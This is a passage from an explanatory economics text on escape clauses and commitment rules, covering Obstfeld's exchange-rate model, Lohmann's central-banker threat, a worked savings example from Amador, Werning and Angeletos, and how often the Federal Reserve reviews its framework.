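Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, found the same problem in a model where governments fix their exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a penalty. He measured the harm from each policy by how much more variable shocks would have to be to do the same harm under an ideal policy. In one example, the figure was 87 per cent for the best escape clause and 100 per cent for an exchange rate that never changed. But the same penalty also allowed two worse outcomes, with figures of 240 and 329 per cent, in which people expected devaluation and the government often did devalue. Obstfeld added that governments rarely know enough about the economy to set the right penalty.

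A penalty high enough to discourage unnecessary exceptions may also prevent necessary ones. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) write in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the penalty for breaking a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed an escape clause that works as a threat. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can dismiss the banker if it accepts an extra loss. Suppose that this extra loss is 2 and the banker wants zero inflation every year. In an ordinary year, dismissing the banker and choosing inflation itself would reduce the government's other losses by only 0.67, so the banker can keep inflation at zero. In a crisis it would reduce them by over 13, so the banker allows 1.58 per cent inflation, just enough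 to avoid dismissal. The average loss is 2.74, slightly less than with the other escape clause. Inflation rises less in a crisis, so people expect less of it beforehand.

In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) notes that the government in this model never dismisses the banker, because the banker always gives way enough to prevent it. She argues that a government is deterred from overriding an institution only if some audience will notice and punish it. Voters can punish a government severely, but few can tell a justified exception from an excuse, while experts can tell the difference but have less power to punish. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained its reasons to an expert audience, and its reputation did not suffer.

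Lohmann also warns that policymakers may stretch an exception for unusual circumstances to include help with their own re-election. A numerical threshold is harder to stretch. In a doctoral thesis, Tischhauser models a central banker who promises to keep interest rates low only until inflation passes a chosen level, after which the banker is free to respond. Of the approaches he compared, this one worked best when the shock that called for low rates was small or large, but another did better when the shock was of intermediate size. The Fed's 2020 conditions did not include a threshold at which high inflation alone would free it to respond.

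### A limit with freedom below it

An escape clause is harder to design when only the chooser knows whether there is an emergency. A doctor's note could confirm the smoker's illness, but many needs leave no such record. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2005), Amador, Werning and Angeletos asked how people should restrict themselves in that case.

Suppose a woman has $100 to divide between this month and next. When she makes her plan, she values spending *c* this month and *k* next month at

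θ log *c* + log *k*,

where θ measures how urgent this month's needs will be. It is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and she will learn it only when the month begins. By then she will also be tempted to spend, and will value the same amounts at θ log *c* + 0.8 log *k*. If nobody else can observe θ, the best restriction she can place on herself is to save at least $44.44 and choose freely within that limit.

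| Urgency θ | Spending she would have planned | Spending with no rule | Spending with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $37.50 | $42.86 | $42.86 |
| 1.0 | $50.00 | $55.56 | $55.56 |
| 1.4 | $58.33 | $63.64 | $55.56 |

The minimum affects her only when θ is above 1, which is half the time. The average urgency in those months is 1.25, and $44.44 is what she would have planned to save at that level. Under this rule, she can't spend as much as she would have planned in a very urgent month, and she still gives in to temptation in a quiet one.

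She could instead allow herself an exception for very urgent months, but she would claim it too often. Even at the highest urgency, her plan would allow her to spend only $60, so if she wants to spend more, temptation must be part of the reason. Amador and colleagues proved that the best restriction in their model always includes some minimum of this kind.

A minimum alone is the best restriction unless more urgent needs become rare too quickly. With her degree of temptation, a 1 per cent rise in θ must not reduce its probability density by more than 6 per cent anywhere below the point where the minimum starts to bind. If the density falls faster, a more complicated restriction does better, such as one that also forbids certain amounts above the minimum.

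The stronger the temptation, the stricter the rule should be. If she gave next month's money a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.8, she should save at least $48.28, and the limit would bind in 86 per cent of months. At a weight of 0.5 or less, she should always save exactly $50. In this example, a completely rigid rule is therefore best only for someone who faces strong temptation. At a weight of 0.8, it would give her little extra protection and remove all her freedom to respond to her needs.

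She could enforce the minimum by putting $44.44 in an account that stays locked until next month. Amador and colleagues also used the model to study spending caps for governments, which know more than citizens about how useful public spending would be but want to spend too much. Halac and Yared extended it to shocks that last from one period to the next, since a government's needs this year often resemble its needs last year.

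### Review dates

People can also keep a rule strict for a fixed period and then reconsider it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that conditions change permanently, after which the outdated rule does 5 units of harm a year until somebody revises it. Count the effort and lost confidence from each review as 6 units of harm. Reviewing the rule every year then does 6 units of harm a year, while reviewing it every five years does about 2.1, including the harm from outdated rules. The total is almost the same for six years and rises to 3.1 for twenty, so the exact interval matters little unless it is very short or very long.

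The Fed has reviewed its framework about every five years, a schedule that Brookings' *The Fed does listen* describes as a promise. Reeve's *The Federal Reserve's 2025 Monetary Policy Framework Review* (2025) lists ten public events and a research conference for the 2025 review. The committee also discussed the review at five consecutive meetings, with the help of ten staff papers, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). It did not make the 2 per cent inflation goal a focus of the review, so it could reconsider how to pursue that goal without encouraging people to expect a higher one.

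Fixing a review date in advance prevents people from calling a review whenever the rule becomes inconvenient, but they should choose the date with care. If the footballer reviews his drinking rule while he is in the pub, he will probably relax it, so he should review it on a morning well before his friends next go out. Other people may also anticipate a review. If the teacher reconsiders her policy every June, students with essays due in July may start late, hoping she will relax it.

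A review every five years is too slow for a sudden change. US inflation passed 4 per cent about eight months after the Fed adopted its 2020 framework, and the next review ended more than four years after that. A rule that relies on periodic reviews still needs an escape clause for the years between them.
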